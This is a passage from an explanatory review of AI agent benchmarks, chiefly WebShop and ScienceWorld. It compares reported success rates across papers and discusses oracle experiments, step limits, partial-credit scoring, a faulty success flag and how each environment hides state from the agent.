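| The human expert's first query | 85.6% |
| The human expert's last query | 87.8% |

The first row uses the same query as the script that succeeded on 9.6% of requests. Perfect choices after the search raise the success rate by 76 points, while changing the query makes a difference of less than four points. Yao and colleagues conclude that choosing is the main bottleneck. The experts had the same bottleneck, since they succeeded on 59.6% of requests while the oracle reached 87.8% with the experts' final queries.

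In the first row, the oracle succeeded 85.4% of the time, even though using the request as the search query fails to bring up the target more than half of the time. It must therefore have earned the full reward with a product other than the target on at least a third of the requests.

Good queries still matter for a real agent. The oracle looks at all 50 results, so it loses nothing if a poor query puts the only suitable product in 43rd place, but an agent with 15 steps is unlikely to get that far down the list. "Choosing" also covers several skills that the oracle doesn't separate: deciding which products to open, recognising an attribute in a seller's wording, selecting the right options and being patient enough to keep looking. The oracle does show that little of the difficulty lies in the order of the steps, which is nearly always to search, open a product, select options and buy.

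### From 40% to 82.6%

Later in 2022, ReAct raised the success rate on the 500 test requests to 40.0%, using PaLM with one worked example and written thoughts. Without the thoughts, the same model succeeded on 30.1%, about the same as the imitation agent trained on a thousand recorded episodes. The thoughts helped the model connect a seller's options to the request, for example by working out that a 39x18x18-inch bench would suit somebody who wanted to save space.

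Agents that rely on prompting alone have stayed in this range, at least with the models in these papers. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 100 requests, and it succeeded on 30% with ReAct. Their own method, which collects lessons from earlier episodes and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, reached 42%. That figure somewhat overstates the method's success rate because it is the best of ten rounds on the same 100 requests. After the first round, the success rate was 29%. Reflexion, in which the agent criticises its failed attempt and tries the same request again, reached 45%.

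Training has made a much bigger difference. GiGPO, the 2025 method that did well on ALFWorld, took the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 7.8% to 72.8%. Several methods from 2026 go further, mostly by giving better credit to individual steps:

- Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, reward the agent during training for each page that brings it closer to the target product.
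- Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, reduce the credit for actions that the site rejects and for runs of actions that achieve nothing.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECOS*, have the model write advice based on its own attempts, and then train it towards the commands that the advice favours.
- Du and colleagues start training a few steps before the end of a successful episode and move the starting point back as the agent improves.

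| Source | Success rate, 7B model | Success rate, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | 78.9% | 75.9% (1.5B) |
| Wang and colleagues | 79.7% | 75.6% (1.5B) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80.5% | 75.5% (3B) |
| Du and colleagues | 82.6% | 80.2% (1.5B) |

The ranking of the 7B results isn't very reliable. Zhang and colleagues test on 128 requests drawn from the 500, and at a success rate of 80%, one run of that size has a standard error of about 3.5 points. They average over three runs, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

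The baselines vary by more than that. GRPO, the simpler method that many of these papers try to beat, scores 66.1% with the 7B model in Du and colleagues' table, 72.6% in Zhang and colleagues', and 75.0% in Huo and colleagues'. All three papers copied these numbers from earlier work. With the 1.5B model, GRPO scores 56.8% in Du and colleagues' table and 71.4% in Huo and colleagues'. A new method could therefore look like a 10-point improvement or a small one, depending on which row its paper copied. Copying also introduces mistakes. Huo and colleagues list identical results, to two decimal places, for a method called HGPO at both model sizes, so at least one of those rows is almost certainly wrong.

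The gap between score and success rate has also narrowed, from 34 points for the 2022 reinforcement learning agent to 10 points for the 7B agent of Du and colleagues, which scores 92.5. One reason may be that Du and colleagues count only full success as a reward in training. A purchase that scores 0.75 gets no reward, so the agent has no incentive to skip the product options.

### Catalogue size and step limit

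The full shop has 1.18 million products and takes a lot of memory to run. WebShop's software also supports versions with 100,000 and 1,000 products. A search returns at most 50 products in any version, which is 5% of the smallest catalogue, 0.05% of the middle one and 0.004% of the full one. In a small shop, even a clumsy query is likely to return the target product.

A small shop also has fewer substitutes, which makes the task harder. The oracle's results show that substitutes account for at least a third of requests in the full catalogue. With 1,000 products, the target may be the only one that fits. Still, an agent probably benefits more from a target that reliably appears in the search results than from a choice of substitutes it has to recognise for itself.

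The requests also change with the size of the catalogue. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) uses the version with 100,000 products and 1,021 human-written requests, about 8% of the full set of each. At that ratio, a shop with 1,000 products would have only about ten human-written requests, far too few for training. WebShop's software can generate more from templates, using a product's attributes and options. These requests can name an attribute such as "waterproof" directly, so the agent doesn't have to work out that "good in the rain" means the same thing.

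Papers often describe WebShop as a shop with over a million products because that is how the benchmark was published.

That description alone doesn't tell a reader which version the agents shopped in.

The step limit sets how many products an agent can compare. For a request with one option, the agent needs one step to search, one to select the option and one to buy. Opening the first product takes another step, and each further product takes two, one to go back and one to open it. If the agent never searches again or opens a detail page, it can look at six products in 15 steps and 14 in 30.

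The step limit is 15 in Du et al. and Zhang et al., 25 in Liao and Liang, and 30 in Huo et al. Liao and Liang chose their limit after a trial with 15 steps, in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that had not been trained on the task, ran out of steps in 80% of episodes. A tight limit would do much less harm to a trained agent that buys quickly.

The same untrained model gets very different results in different set-ups. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B succeeds on 1.6% of requests, while Du and colleagues report 7.8%, or 19.5% with ReAct prompting. In Liao and Liang's experiments, it succeeded on 28 of 100 requests. Their agent had 25 steps, a shop with 100,000 products, a list of the buttons it could click and a record of all its earlier actions. These settings all differ between the experiments, so we can't tell from the results which of them matters most.

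### Trained agents and human shoppers

On the numbers alone, trained agents passed the human experts' 59.6% in 2025 and are now more than 20 points above it. They are also well above the best individual worker's 69.5%. ReAct reached only 40.0% on the same 500 requests used for the human figure.

It is harder to say whether the newer agents would win under the same conditions. One difference favoured the human experts, who had no 15-step limit. They visited 11.3 pages per request on average and 114 in their longest episode, so an agent that does better within 15 steps is impressive.

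Most of the other differences favour the agents. Some agents may have shopped in a smaller catalogue, with easier requests. The agents also practised for thousands of episodes with the same program that scores the test, so they could learn its quirks. For example, it gives no credit for a colour in the title unless the agent also selects it as an option. The workers had a written guide and a short qualifying test. They earned 70 cents for each completed episode whatever their score, so they had little reason to keep looking after finding something that seemed good enough.

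The human score also understates how well people shopped, because the scoring program took about eight points off the best workers for differences in wording. Trained agents may lose fewer points this way if they have learned to prefer listings that repeat the expected words. In a fair comparison, people and agents would shop for the same requests in the same catalogue, and somebody would score both sets of purchases by hand.

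## ScienceWorld: carrying out school science experiments

In ALFWorld and WebShop, nothing changes unless the agent does something. A potato that the agent has heated stays hot, and the products in the shop never sell out. In ScienceWorld, things also change on their own. Ice left on the kitchen counter melts, a plant dies if the agent doesn't water it, and a hot object in a wooden cupboard can start a fire that heats other things in the room. The agent has to wait for some processes and interrupt others in time, and it often needs to take a measurement to find out what has happened.

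### A house with its own physics

The simulated world is a house with ten locations: a kitchen, bathroom, bedroom, living room, hallway, workshop, art studio, greenhouse, foundry and outdoor area. The layout is the same in every episode, but the contents vary. For example, the living room may or may not have a bookcase, and the books in it can differ. Wang, Jansen and colleagues created 195 types of object for this world, including 23 animals, 11 plants, 25 substances and 13 electrical components.

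The agent has 25 actions. Some are common in text games, such as opening a door or picking something up. Others are for laboratory work, such as connecting two electrical parts, mixing the contents of a container, or using a thermometer on something. There is also a "wait" command. Five of the actions take two objects, so with about 200 types of object, these five allow about 5 × 200 × 200 = 200,000 combinations at each step, hardly any of which make sense. If a command could refer to more than one object, the simulator returns a numbered list for the agent to choose from, which is more helpful than ALFWorld's "Nothing happens".

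In most text-game tools, including ALFWorld's engine, TextWorld, the world changes only in response to the player. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a new simulator of about 40,000 lines of code, with separate engines for different parts of the science curriculum.

The heat engine matters in most tasks. Every object has a temperature, and objects in the same container exchange heat at every step, at a rate that depends on their materials. In an invented example, a pan of water at 20°C sits on a burner at 220°C, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The water reaches 40°C, 58°C, 74°C and 89°C, and passes its boiling point on the fifth step. If each step closed only a twentieth of the gap, as it might with a ceramic pot, boiling would take ten steps. The agent isn't shown these calculations, so it has to keep checking the water or the thermometer. Materials also have melting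 and combustion points, so an object left on the stove may burn to ash while the agent is away.

The circuit engine simulates simple loops of batteries, wires, bulbs and motors, but does not model resistance. Every ordinary object has two hidden terminals, so an agent can wire a fork or a plastic cup into a circuit and see whether the bulb lights. The chemistry engine has a fixed set of reactions, such as salt and water making salt water, or blue and yellow paint making green.

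Living things go through stages, from seed to seedling to adult plant, as long as they have what they need. When a bee carries pollen between two flowers, the simulator combines the parents' genes, and the offspring show whichever trait is dominant. The simulator models friction only on ramps, where it reports a sliding block's position in words, for example that it is 60% of the way down.

### Thirty tasks and 7,200 variations

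| Topic | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of state | 4 | Boil, melt or freeze a substance, or change its state in any way |
| Measurement | 3 | Take a temperature, or find out whether a substance melts above a given temperature |
| Electrical circuits | 4 | Power a device, or test whether something conducts |
| Classification | 4 | Find a living thing, a non-living thing, a plant or an animal and put it in a box |
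| Growing plants | 2 | Grow a plant from seed, or grow a fruit with the help of bees |
| Chemistry | 3 | Follow a recipe, or mix paints to get a colour |
| Life spans | 3 | Pick out the longest-lived or shortest-lived animal, or both |
| Life stages | 2 | Point out the stages of a plant's or an animal's life in order |
| Forces | 3 | Compare the angle or the friction of two ramps |
| Genetics | 2 | Find out whether a plant's trait is dominant or recessive |

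Each task has between 10 and 1,400 variations. Half of the 7,200 variations across all tasks are for training, and the rest are for development and testing. A variation changes the substance or object, the agent's starting point and the contents of the rooms. In some heating tasks it also disables the stove, so the agent has to find another source of heat.

The tasks vary widely in length. To compare two animals' life spans, an agent only has to find the animals and know something about them. To work out whether white flowers are a dominant trait, it has to grow two generations of plants and count the flowers.

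### How the score adds up

Every task has a few required goals. For melting, the agent has to use the "focus on" command to indicate which substance it's going to melt, and the substance has to turn from solid to liquid. The command doesn't change anything in the house. It is meant to show that the agent melted the substance on purpose and didn't just leave it out.

Each task also has between two and 15 optional subgoals, such as raising the substance's temperature by 10°C. Required and optional goals both add to the score, which runs from 0 to 1, though later papers usually multiply it by 100. Wang and colleagues included the optional goals to give an agent in training some feedback before it completes a whole experiment. These goals follow the usual method, so partial scores probably favour agents that use it. An agent that fails halfway through heating something on the stove may get more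 credit than one that fails halfway through building a campfire.

In some tasks the agent has to change something in the world, such as growing a fruit. In others it has to draw a conclusion and report it by choosing between two boxes. The electrical-conductivity task with the metal fork is one of these, and Wang and colleagues print a shortened transcript of it:

1. The task description tells the agent to focus on the fork before testing it.
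2. The agent starts in a random room and walks to the kitchen. Reaching the room with the fork is the first milestone in the transcript.
3. It types "focus on metal fork" and picks up the fork.
4. It walks to the workshop, another milestone, where it finds a battery, a red light bulb, a switch, some wires and the two boxes.
5. It connects the battery to an orange wire and the fork to the bulb, and carries on until the circuit is complete, which is a milestone too.
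6. It examines the bulb, reads that it is on, and moves the fork to the blue box, the one for conductors.

The score passes 0.5 and 0.7 on the way and reaches 1.0 when the fork goes into the box.

Wiring the circuit is the fiddly part of testing whether a fork conducts electricity. A loop of battery, wire, fork, bulb and second wire needs five "connect" commands, each naming a terminal on both parts. If the bulb lights, the fork conducts, but if it stays dark, either the fork is an insulator or the agent may have made a wiring mistake. A careful experimenter would then try the same circuit with something known to conduct.

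### The fork and unknown substance B

A language model can identify a metal fork as conductive without building a circuit, so it could fetch the fork and put it straight in the blue box. ScienceWorld therefore has a second version of the task, in which the object has a name like "unknown substance B" and the simulator generates its properties at random. The rooms, equipment and procedure are otherwise the same, but the agent can't answer from memory. Melting points, friction and genetics have similar pairs of tasks.

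Both tasks in a pair require an agent to navigate the house and handle objects, so if it does well with forks and badly with unknown substances, it has probably been relying on recall. If it does equally well on both, it can probably carry out the experiment. A score on the fork task alone can't distinguish between these two agents.

Guessing complicates the comparison. An agent that puts substance B in one of the boxes without testing it will be right about half of the time if conductors and insulators are equally common. A 50% success rate on the unknown version could therefore come from an agent that never builds a circuit, so it would help to check whether the successful agents built one.

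In 2022 no agent was good enough for the comparison to work. DRRN, the best of them, scored 0.07 on the known version and 0.20 on the unknown one, whereas recall would have produced a higher score on the known version. The other four learning agents scored 0.05 or less on both. Wang and colleagues note that agents had so much trouble with basics like moving around the house that they never reached the point where knowledge would help.

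The comparison should be much more useful with today's models, but later papers often drop it. Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, test agents on 24 of the 30 task types. The six missing types include the unknown versions of the melting-point, friction and genetics tasks, so only conductivity is tested in both known and unknown versions. They report one success rate for the two versions combined. Their best agent, which uses GPT-4o, solved ten of these 20 episodes, but the combined rate doesn't show whether it solved all ten known ones and none of the unknown ones, or five of each.

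The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released ScienceWorld, has since extended the idea in a newer benchmark, DiscoveryWorld. According to Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026), all of DiscoveryWorld's tasks have fictional settings, so that an agent can't rely on what it already knows. The scoring also checks whether the agent understood its discovery, to guard against lucky guesses. Some of the best systems complete about 20% of the harder tasks, compared with about 70% for scientists with advanced degrees. Those systems were about a year old when Ai2 published the comparison in April 2026, so current ones may do better.

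### The 2022 agents

Wang and colleagues tested five learning agents and an agent that chose at random from the valid actions. Each episode lasted at most 100 steps.

| Agent | Parameters | Uses a list of valid actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | Yes | 0.03 |
| DRRN | 1.5 million | Yes | 0.17 |
| KG-A2C | 5.5 million | No | 0.11 |
| CALM | 131 million | No | 0.05 |
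| Behaviour cloning | 11 billion | Yes | 0.08 |
| Decision transformer | 11 billion | Yes | 0.08 |

(The figure for random choice is the mean of its scores on the 30 tasks.)

DRRN (deep reinforcement relevance network) is a small network that learns by trial and error to score each valid action given the current observation. KG-A2C keeps a graph of what it has seen and uses it to fill in command templates. In CALM, a version of the language model GPT-2 proposes 30 commands, and a smaller network picks one. The two largest agents are language models that first trained on school science questions and then learned to imitate ScienceWorld's expert programs from more than 200,000 recorded steps.

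These scores are very low. DRRN got 0.04 on melting, a task the paper describes as easy for fifth-graders. The highest score on any task was 0.63, which the random agent got for finding a non-living thing and putting it in a box. Focusing on any non-living thing in the house earns most of the points, and almost everything there is non-living. The learning agents also earned most of these points quickly, but then struggled to carry the object to the box.

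The most widely noticed result is that DRRN, with 1.5 million parameters, beat a behaviour-cloning agent with 11 billion. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that practice in an environment teaches things that reading doesn't. But in the paper's appendix, a 770-million-parameter version of the behaviour-cloning agent, which learned only from recordings, also scores 0.17, the same as DRRN. The 11-billion-parameter version's low score may therefore be due more to that particular model than to its lack of practice, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

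The comparison also favoured DRRN because Wang and colleagues trained a new DRRN for each task, while the large language models seem to have learned all 30 tasks at once.

All but two of the agents relied on the list of valid actions. Without it, the behaviour-cloning agent mostly generated commands that the simulator rejected or that achieved nothing, and it scored zero. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model generate 16 commands and ran the highest-ranked one that was also on the list, so part of its score of 0.08 comes from the list.

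### Scores since 2022

Ai2 reports that leading models had reached the low 80s (out of 100) on ScienceWorld by early 2025. The figure comes from TALES, a set of text-game benchmarks from Microsoft Research that includes ScienceWorld. Ai2 compares this with scores below 10% in 2022 and says the early models failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld. But the early models' score of 0.08 is an average that includes partial credit, so they must have completed less than 8% of the experiments.

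Papers on language agents use a wide range of set-ups, and their results are correspondingly varied:

- Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, change what the model writes before each action. Where ReAct asks for a thought about what to do next, ReflAct asks the model to describe its current state in relation to the goal.
- Jung and Jung build on ReflAct. Their model first writes a plan with four subgoals and then reflects on whichever one it is working on.
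- Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, have the model propose up to eight actions, predict the result of each, and use the predictions to choose.
- Wang, Yan and colleagues, whose milestone method also did well on WebShop, train small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning.

| Source | Agent | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
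| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o, ReAct | 68.7 | 55.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o, ReflAct | 68.9 | 57.8% |
| Jung and Jung | GPT-4o, ReAct | 71.7 | 59.2% |
| Jung and Jung | GPT-4o, ReflAct | 67.2 | 55.5% |
| Jung and Jung | GPT-4o, ReflAct with subgoals | 73.5 | 64.0% |
| Wang, Yan and colleagues | GPT-4o, ReAct | 54.3 | 45.4% |
| Wang, Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReAct | 47.8 | 36.7% |
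| Wang, Yan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 83.7 | 64.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | Not reported | 52.2% |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, with predictions | Not reported | 56.7% |

GPT-4o with ReAct appears three times, with success rates from 45.4% to 59.2%. The first two come from the same 211 test episodes, and the gap between them is only about three points. But that's enough to reverse a conclusion. Kim and colleagues found that ReflAct beat ReAct by two points with GPT-4o, while in Jung and Jung's runs it lost by almost four. (With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, ReflAct won in both papers.)

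The lowest of the three figures is the most widely repeated. Liu, Kai and colleagues give the same GPT-4o and Gemini results in their October 2026 paper. Papers on ALFWorld similarly repeat the 48% figure for GPT-4o.

Training greatly improves small models on ScienceWorld, as it does on the other two benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 4.2% of episodes before training and 64.3% after. The same method brought it to 94.5% on ALFWorld and 79.7% on WebShop, so ScienceWorld has the most room for improvement. These results don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do considerably better.

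Jung and Jung's results by type of task show where GPT-4o succeeds and fails:

| Type of task | Episodes | ReAct | ReflAct with subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 40 | 97.5% | 100% |
| Life spans | 30 | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 26 | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| Measurement | 20 | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Changes of state | 36 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Life stages | 9 | 44.4% | 0% |
| Conductivity | 20 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
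| Growing plants | 20 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Other circuits | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The two easiest task types make up a third of the episodes, and neither involves an experiment. The tasks that look most like laboratory work, such as building circuits and growing plants, are among the hardest.

The models often struggle with the procedure. Jung and Jung found that many of the plans for melting tasks merely restated the goal, with subgoals like "change its state to liquid", and never mentioned a source of heat. When they added instructions about the procedure to the planning prompt, GPT-4o's success on the state-change tasks rose by up to 16.7 points. The models also still struggle to give valid commands. The simulator rejected about a third of the actions GPT-4o attempted with ReflAct, and for Llama-3.1-8B the share rose from 14.5% in the first third of an episode to 71.4% in the last.

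### Partial credit and step limits

The gap between score and success rate is large in every row of the table that has both. In an extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B earned partial credit in 14 of the 18 freezing and melting episodes in Jung and Jung's test but completed none of them. An agent can earn partial credit for finding the substance, focusing on it and turning on the stove, even if it doesn't melt anything.

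Average score and success rate can also rank agents differently. Jung and Jung tried a version of their method that searches for a better plan before starting. With GPT-4o, it had a higher average score than the simple version (74.9 vs. 73.5) but a slightly lower success rate (63.5% vs. 64.0%).

Training on subgoals may widen the gap between score and success. In ScienceWorld, Wang, Yan and colleagues reward the model for each subgoal that the simulator reports, and the score also depends on subgoals. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the same model trained with GiGPO by 14.5 points on score and 10.9 points on success, so the subgoal rewards helped it finish experiments but helped more with the intermediate steps.

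Step limits are a particular problem in ScienceWorld because some processes take time. Wang, Yan and colleagues note that its tasks often need more than 30 steps, yet they set the limit at 30. Lu and colleagues use the same limit. Jung and Jung set the limit by task, from 10 steps for some life-span tasks to 120 for measuring a melting point.

Even so, they allow only 30 steps for growing a plant and 60 for growing a fruit, and they blame this for the near-zero success rates on those tasks. That's plausible, because a seed needs time to grow however well the agent plans. But the results would look the same if the models didn't know how to look after a plant, so it's hard to be sure without runs that have a longer limit.

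Lu and colleagues also report the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of five attempts. By that measure, GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct solves 62.2% of their 90 tasks, ten percentage points more than in a single attempt.

### Teleporting

ScienceWorld has five optional simplifications and an "easy" mode that turns them all on. One opens every container in advance, and another provides flower pots that water themselves. The most important is probably teleporting, which lets the agent jump to any room with a single command.

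The example in Kim and colleagues' prompts uses teleporting. The task is to make green paint, and the agent starts in the bedroom. It looks around, teleports to the art studio, looks around again, pours blue and yellow paint into a cup, mixes them and focuses on the result. Only one of these seven actions moves the agent between rooms. Without teleporting, it would have to find its way through the house, which the 2022 agents were bad at.

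Some of the improvement since 2022 may therefore come from easier settings. The amount is hard to determine because the ScienceWorld paper doesn't specify which simplifications its own agents had. Teleporting also leaves more of a 30-step limit for the experiment.

### Focusing on the wrong thing

The "focus on" command causes trouble for agents because it has no equivalent in a real laboratory. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a ReAct agent never focuses on its target, repeatedly declares that it has finished, and fails the episode. Their own agent, which has a note from earlier experience to focus on the object before picking it up, gets the full score.

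When the agent should focus on an object depends on the task. In the conductivity task, it should focus first, before picking up the fork. In the paint task, it should focus last, because the green paint doesn't exist until then. Jung and Jung's search method prefers plans in which the agent focuses on an object only after obtaining it, which works for the paint task but could mislead the agent in the conductivity task.

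It is less clear what happens when an agent focuses on the wrong object. In several tasks, the agent gives its answer by focusing on an object, such as the longest-lived animal. If wrong answers had no penalty, an agent could focus on each animal in turn until it found the right one. Wang and colleagues mention that episodes can end in failure as well as success, which suggests that some mistakes are final, but they don't list those mistakes or describe any penalty for a wrong focus. Anyone comparing scores would need to know this, since an early mistake that ends the episode also rules out further partial credit.

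### The unreliable success flag

ScienceWorld reports a score for each episode and a flag that indicates whether the agent succeeded. In 2025 Kim and colleagues discovered that the flag can indicate success when the score is low. They found the same bug in Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, where the flag sometimes recorded a success after the agent had died. Jung and Jung repeated the warning in 2026 and traced the bug to ScienceWorld's getCompleted() function, which can return "True" at low scores.

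Neither paper explains the cause. The flag may record that the episode is over, whether it ended well or badly. If so, an agent that made a fatal mistake on its third step would count as a success. A paper that relied on the flag could report too high a success rate, and the error would be largest for agents that often fail in this way.

Both papers ignore the flag and count an episode as a success if its score is at least 0.7. This excludes the worst errors, but it's a generous rule. In the transcript of the conductivity task, the score reaches 0.7 before the agent has put the fork in a box, so an agent that stopped there would pass without having answered the question. The rule can never give a lower success rate than one that requires the full score, so the 55.9% and 64.0% in the table are best read as upper limits on the share of experiments that the agents completed.

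The same two papers require a score of exactly 1.0 for Jericho and don't explain why their threshold for ScienceWorld is lower. Wang, Yan and colleagues report a success rate for ScienceWorld without saying what counts as success, so their 64.3% may not measure the same thing as Jung and Jung's 64.0%.

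## What each environment hides from the agent

The programs behind ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld keep a complete record of their worlds, but at each step the agent reads only a small part of it. An ALFWorld agent standing at the fridge doesn't know what is in the drawers. If it could read the whole record, it could plan every step before its first move.

### The POMDP

The usual formal model of an environment that hides part of its state from the agent is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Wang and colleagues describe ScienceWorld with seven components, ⟨S, T, A, R, O, Ω, γ⟩, and the same components describe ALFWorld and WebShop.

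| Item | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states, where a state is everything that affects what happens next | ALFWorld: the full list of facts, such as in(mug, microwave) and closed(microwave) |
| A | The actions | WebShop: type a query, or click a button on the current page |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | ScienceWorld: after a "wait", a pan on a lit burner is hotter |
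| R | The reward for taking an action in a state | WebShop: the formula that scores a purchase |
| O | The possible observations | ALFWorld: every sentence the templates can produce |
| Ω | The probability of each observation in a given state | ScienceWorld: "look around" lists what is on the counter and omits what is in a closed cupboard |
| γ | The discount, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | ALFWorld, with γ = 0.99: a success at step 9 is worth 0.91, and one at step 49 is worth 0.61 |

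"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Observations don't have this property. Two agents can read the same sentence about an empty fridge while their mugs are in different drawers, so the same next command can have different results.

The agent aims to choose actions that maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. Discounting favours short episodes during training, but the success rate does not include the discount.

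WebShop is deterministic, so the same click or query always leads to the same page. The agent is uncertain only because it doesn't know what the shop contains. Yao and colleagues define a state as a single web page, so the rest of the catalogue is formally part of T, the rule that decides which page comes next, rather than part of a hidden state. This makes little difference to the agent, which has to search the catalogue either way.

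### Updating a belief by hand

An agent that can't read the state can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done so far:

b(s) = P(s | all observations and actions so far)

Suppose a kitchen has four closed receptacles and an apple is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent opens one of them, the fridge, and finds it empty. To update its belief, it multiplies the probability for each receptacle by the chance of finding the fridge empty if the apple were in that receptacle. The results add up to 3/4, so it divides each by 3/4 to make them total 1.

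| Where the apple might be | Before | Chance of an empty fridge | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microwave | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Cabinet 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Cabinet 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If the microwave is empty too, the apple has a 1/2 chance of being in each of the two cabinets. If cabinet 1 is also empty, the agent knows that the apple is in cabinet 2 before opening it.

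If the apple is equally likely to be in any of the four receptacles, the agent opens 2.5 of them on average, whatever order it chooses. The order matters if the probabilities are unequal. When the apple is in the fridge with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three places with probability 0.1, the agent opens 1.6 receptacles on average if it starts with the fridge and 3.4 if it leaves the fridge until last.

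The apple stays where it is, so this update only has to deal with what the agent saw. The general rule also allows for changes in the world:

new b(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum moves the old belief forward by one step, and the first factor corrects it with the new observation o. The sum matters in ScienceWorld. If an agent measures a pan of water at 20°C, leaves it on a hot burner and spends five steps in another room, it should expect the water to be close to boiling, even though it has read nothing about the pan since.

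Some observations are ambiguous. Suppose an unknown substance has an even chance of conducting electricity, and the agent wires one circuit in five wrongly. If the bulb stays dark, the substance may be an insulator (0.5 × 1 = 0.5) or a conductor in a badly wired circuit (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The probability that it conducts is then 0.1/0.6, or one in six.

Language agents don't normally calculate any of this. Their prompt contains a record of earlier observations, and any belief they hold is implicit in how they respond to it.

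### What is hidden and what reveals it

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | Which receptacle holds the object | The catalogue, the products' attribute lists and the checklist for the request | The contents of rooms and closed containers and, in some tasks, physical properties |
| What reveals it | Going to a receptacle and, if it is closed, opening it | Searching and opening products; nothing reveals the attribute lists or the checklist | Looking around, opening containers, measuring, running an experiment |
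| Do hidden facts change on their own? | No | No | Yes: things heat up, cool down, grow and die |
| What the agent has to remember | Places it has searched, and what it has done to the object | Products it has compared, and the queries it has tried | Where equipment is, earlier readings, and when it last watered a plant |

In ALFWorld, an agent can recover much of what it forgets by taking extra steps. The opening list of furniture gives it all the possible places. If it forgets whether it has washed a bowl, it can type "examine" and read whether the bowl is clean. If it returns to a cabinet it opened earlier, it reads that the cabinet is open. But countertops and shelves have no doors, so nothing marks them as searched.

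In WebShop, the most important hidden facts are a product's attributes, and the agent can never check them in time to use them. It can guess them from the listing, but only the reward would show whether it guessed right, and the reward comes at the end of the episode.

How much ScienceWorld hides depends on its settings. Its task descriptions often reveal a location, for example that the metal fork is around the kitchen. With the optional simplifications on, every container is already open, so one teleport and one "look around" reveal everything in a room.

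### Searching, experimenting and remembering

Partial observability can require an agent to search for something, infer a property by experiment, or remember what it has already seen. A benchmark can be hard in one of these ways and easy in the others.

ALFWorld mainly tests searching. WebShop also requires searching, but its hidden-answer experiment showed that most of the difficulty was in recognising a suitable product once it is on the screen. ScienceWorld requires less searching than either, at least when the task description names the room.

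Only ScienceWorld tests inference by experiment, and only in six of its 30 tasks. Each of the six depends on a fact that general knowledge can't supply: the temperature of an object, the angle of a ramp, or the melting point, conductivity, friction or genetics of something with a made-up name. In ALFWorld, every microwave heats and every sink cleans, so the agent never has to find out how a particular object behaves. A high ALFWorld score is therefore not evidence that an agent can design or interpret an experiment.

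Memory helps in all three benchmarks, but to different degrees. An ALFWorld agent needs to keep track of the places it has searched. A WebShop agent needs to remember earlier products only if it looks at more than one. In ScienceWorld's genetics tasks, the agent needs to keep a running count of flowers.

### Experiments on memory

Shridhar and colleagues tested whether observations matter by training a version of BUTLER that received no feedback. It completed no tasks in the 3D simulator, while the normal agent completed 18.8% in seen rooms and 10.1% in unseen rooms. So memorising sequences of actions doesn't work, even in rooms from the training set.

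The normal agent reads the opening list of furniture and a queue of recent observations. The queue leaves out duplicates, so repeated "Nothing happens" replies can't push out everything useful. BUTLER also has a recurrent network that carries a compressed summary of the episode between steps.

Shridhar and colleagues varied or removed these parts one at a time, with eight training runs for each version. The recurrent network helped most in seen rooms, where it is useful to keep track of objects' locations. Keeping the opening list in view made little difference in seen rooms but helped in unseen ones, because the agent could copy the names of unfamiliar furniture from it. The paper plots these results as learning curves without final figures, so readers can tell which parts helped but not by how much.

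When Yao and colleagues gave their WebShop imitation agent its previous observation and last five actions as well as the current page, its average score fell from 59.9 to 57.3. They concluded that using the past would take more advanced techniques. Limited training data may also have contributed, since the model that picks buttons learned from only 9,558 human clicks, which isn't much for learning what to ignore in a longer input.

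The human shoppers used memory. One, looking for a hand-painted pillow cover with a gingko pattern, opened a product, read its description, looked at several others, then went back to the first and bought it, taking 17 actions and earning the full reward. Yao and colleagues cite this as an example of the long-term memory that their agent lacks. On the same request, their agent bought the first product it opened, so it would have needed to look at a second one before memory could help.

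Later evidence suggests that the form of the record matters more than its length. In *NeSyFS*, Xu and Fekri (2026) tested this on all three benchmarks by having a model check whether a proposed action served the task and comparing its verdicts with human annotations. The model received the past as the full record, a summary written by a language model, or facts from a knowledge graph. The graph stores short statements, such as that mug 1 is in cabinet 2, and drops them when they go out of date.

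| Checking model | Benchmark | Errors, full record | Errors, summary | Errors, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ALFWorld | 57 | 52 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | WebShop | 87 | 89 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | ScienceWorld | 95 | 89 | 77 |
| GPT-5-mini | ALFWorld | 82 | 77 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | WebShop | 113 | 110 | 72 |
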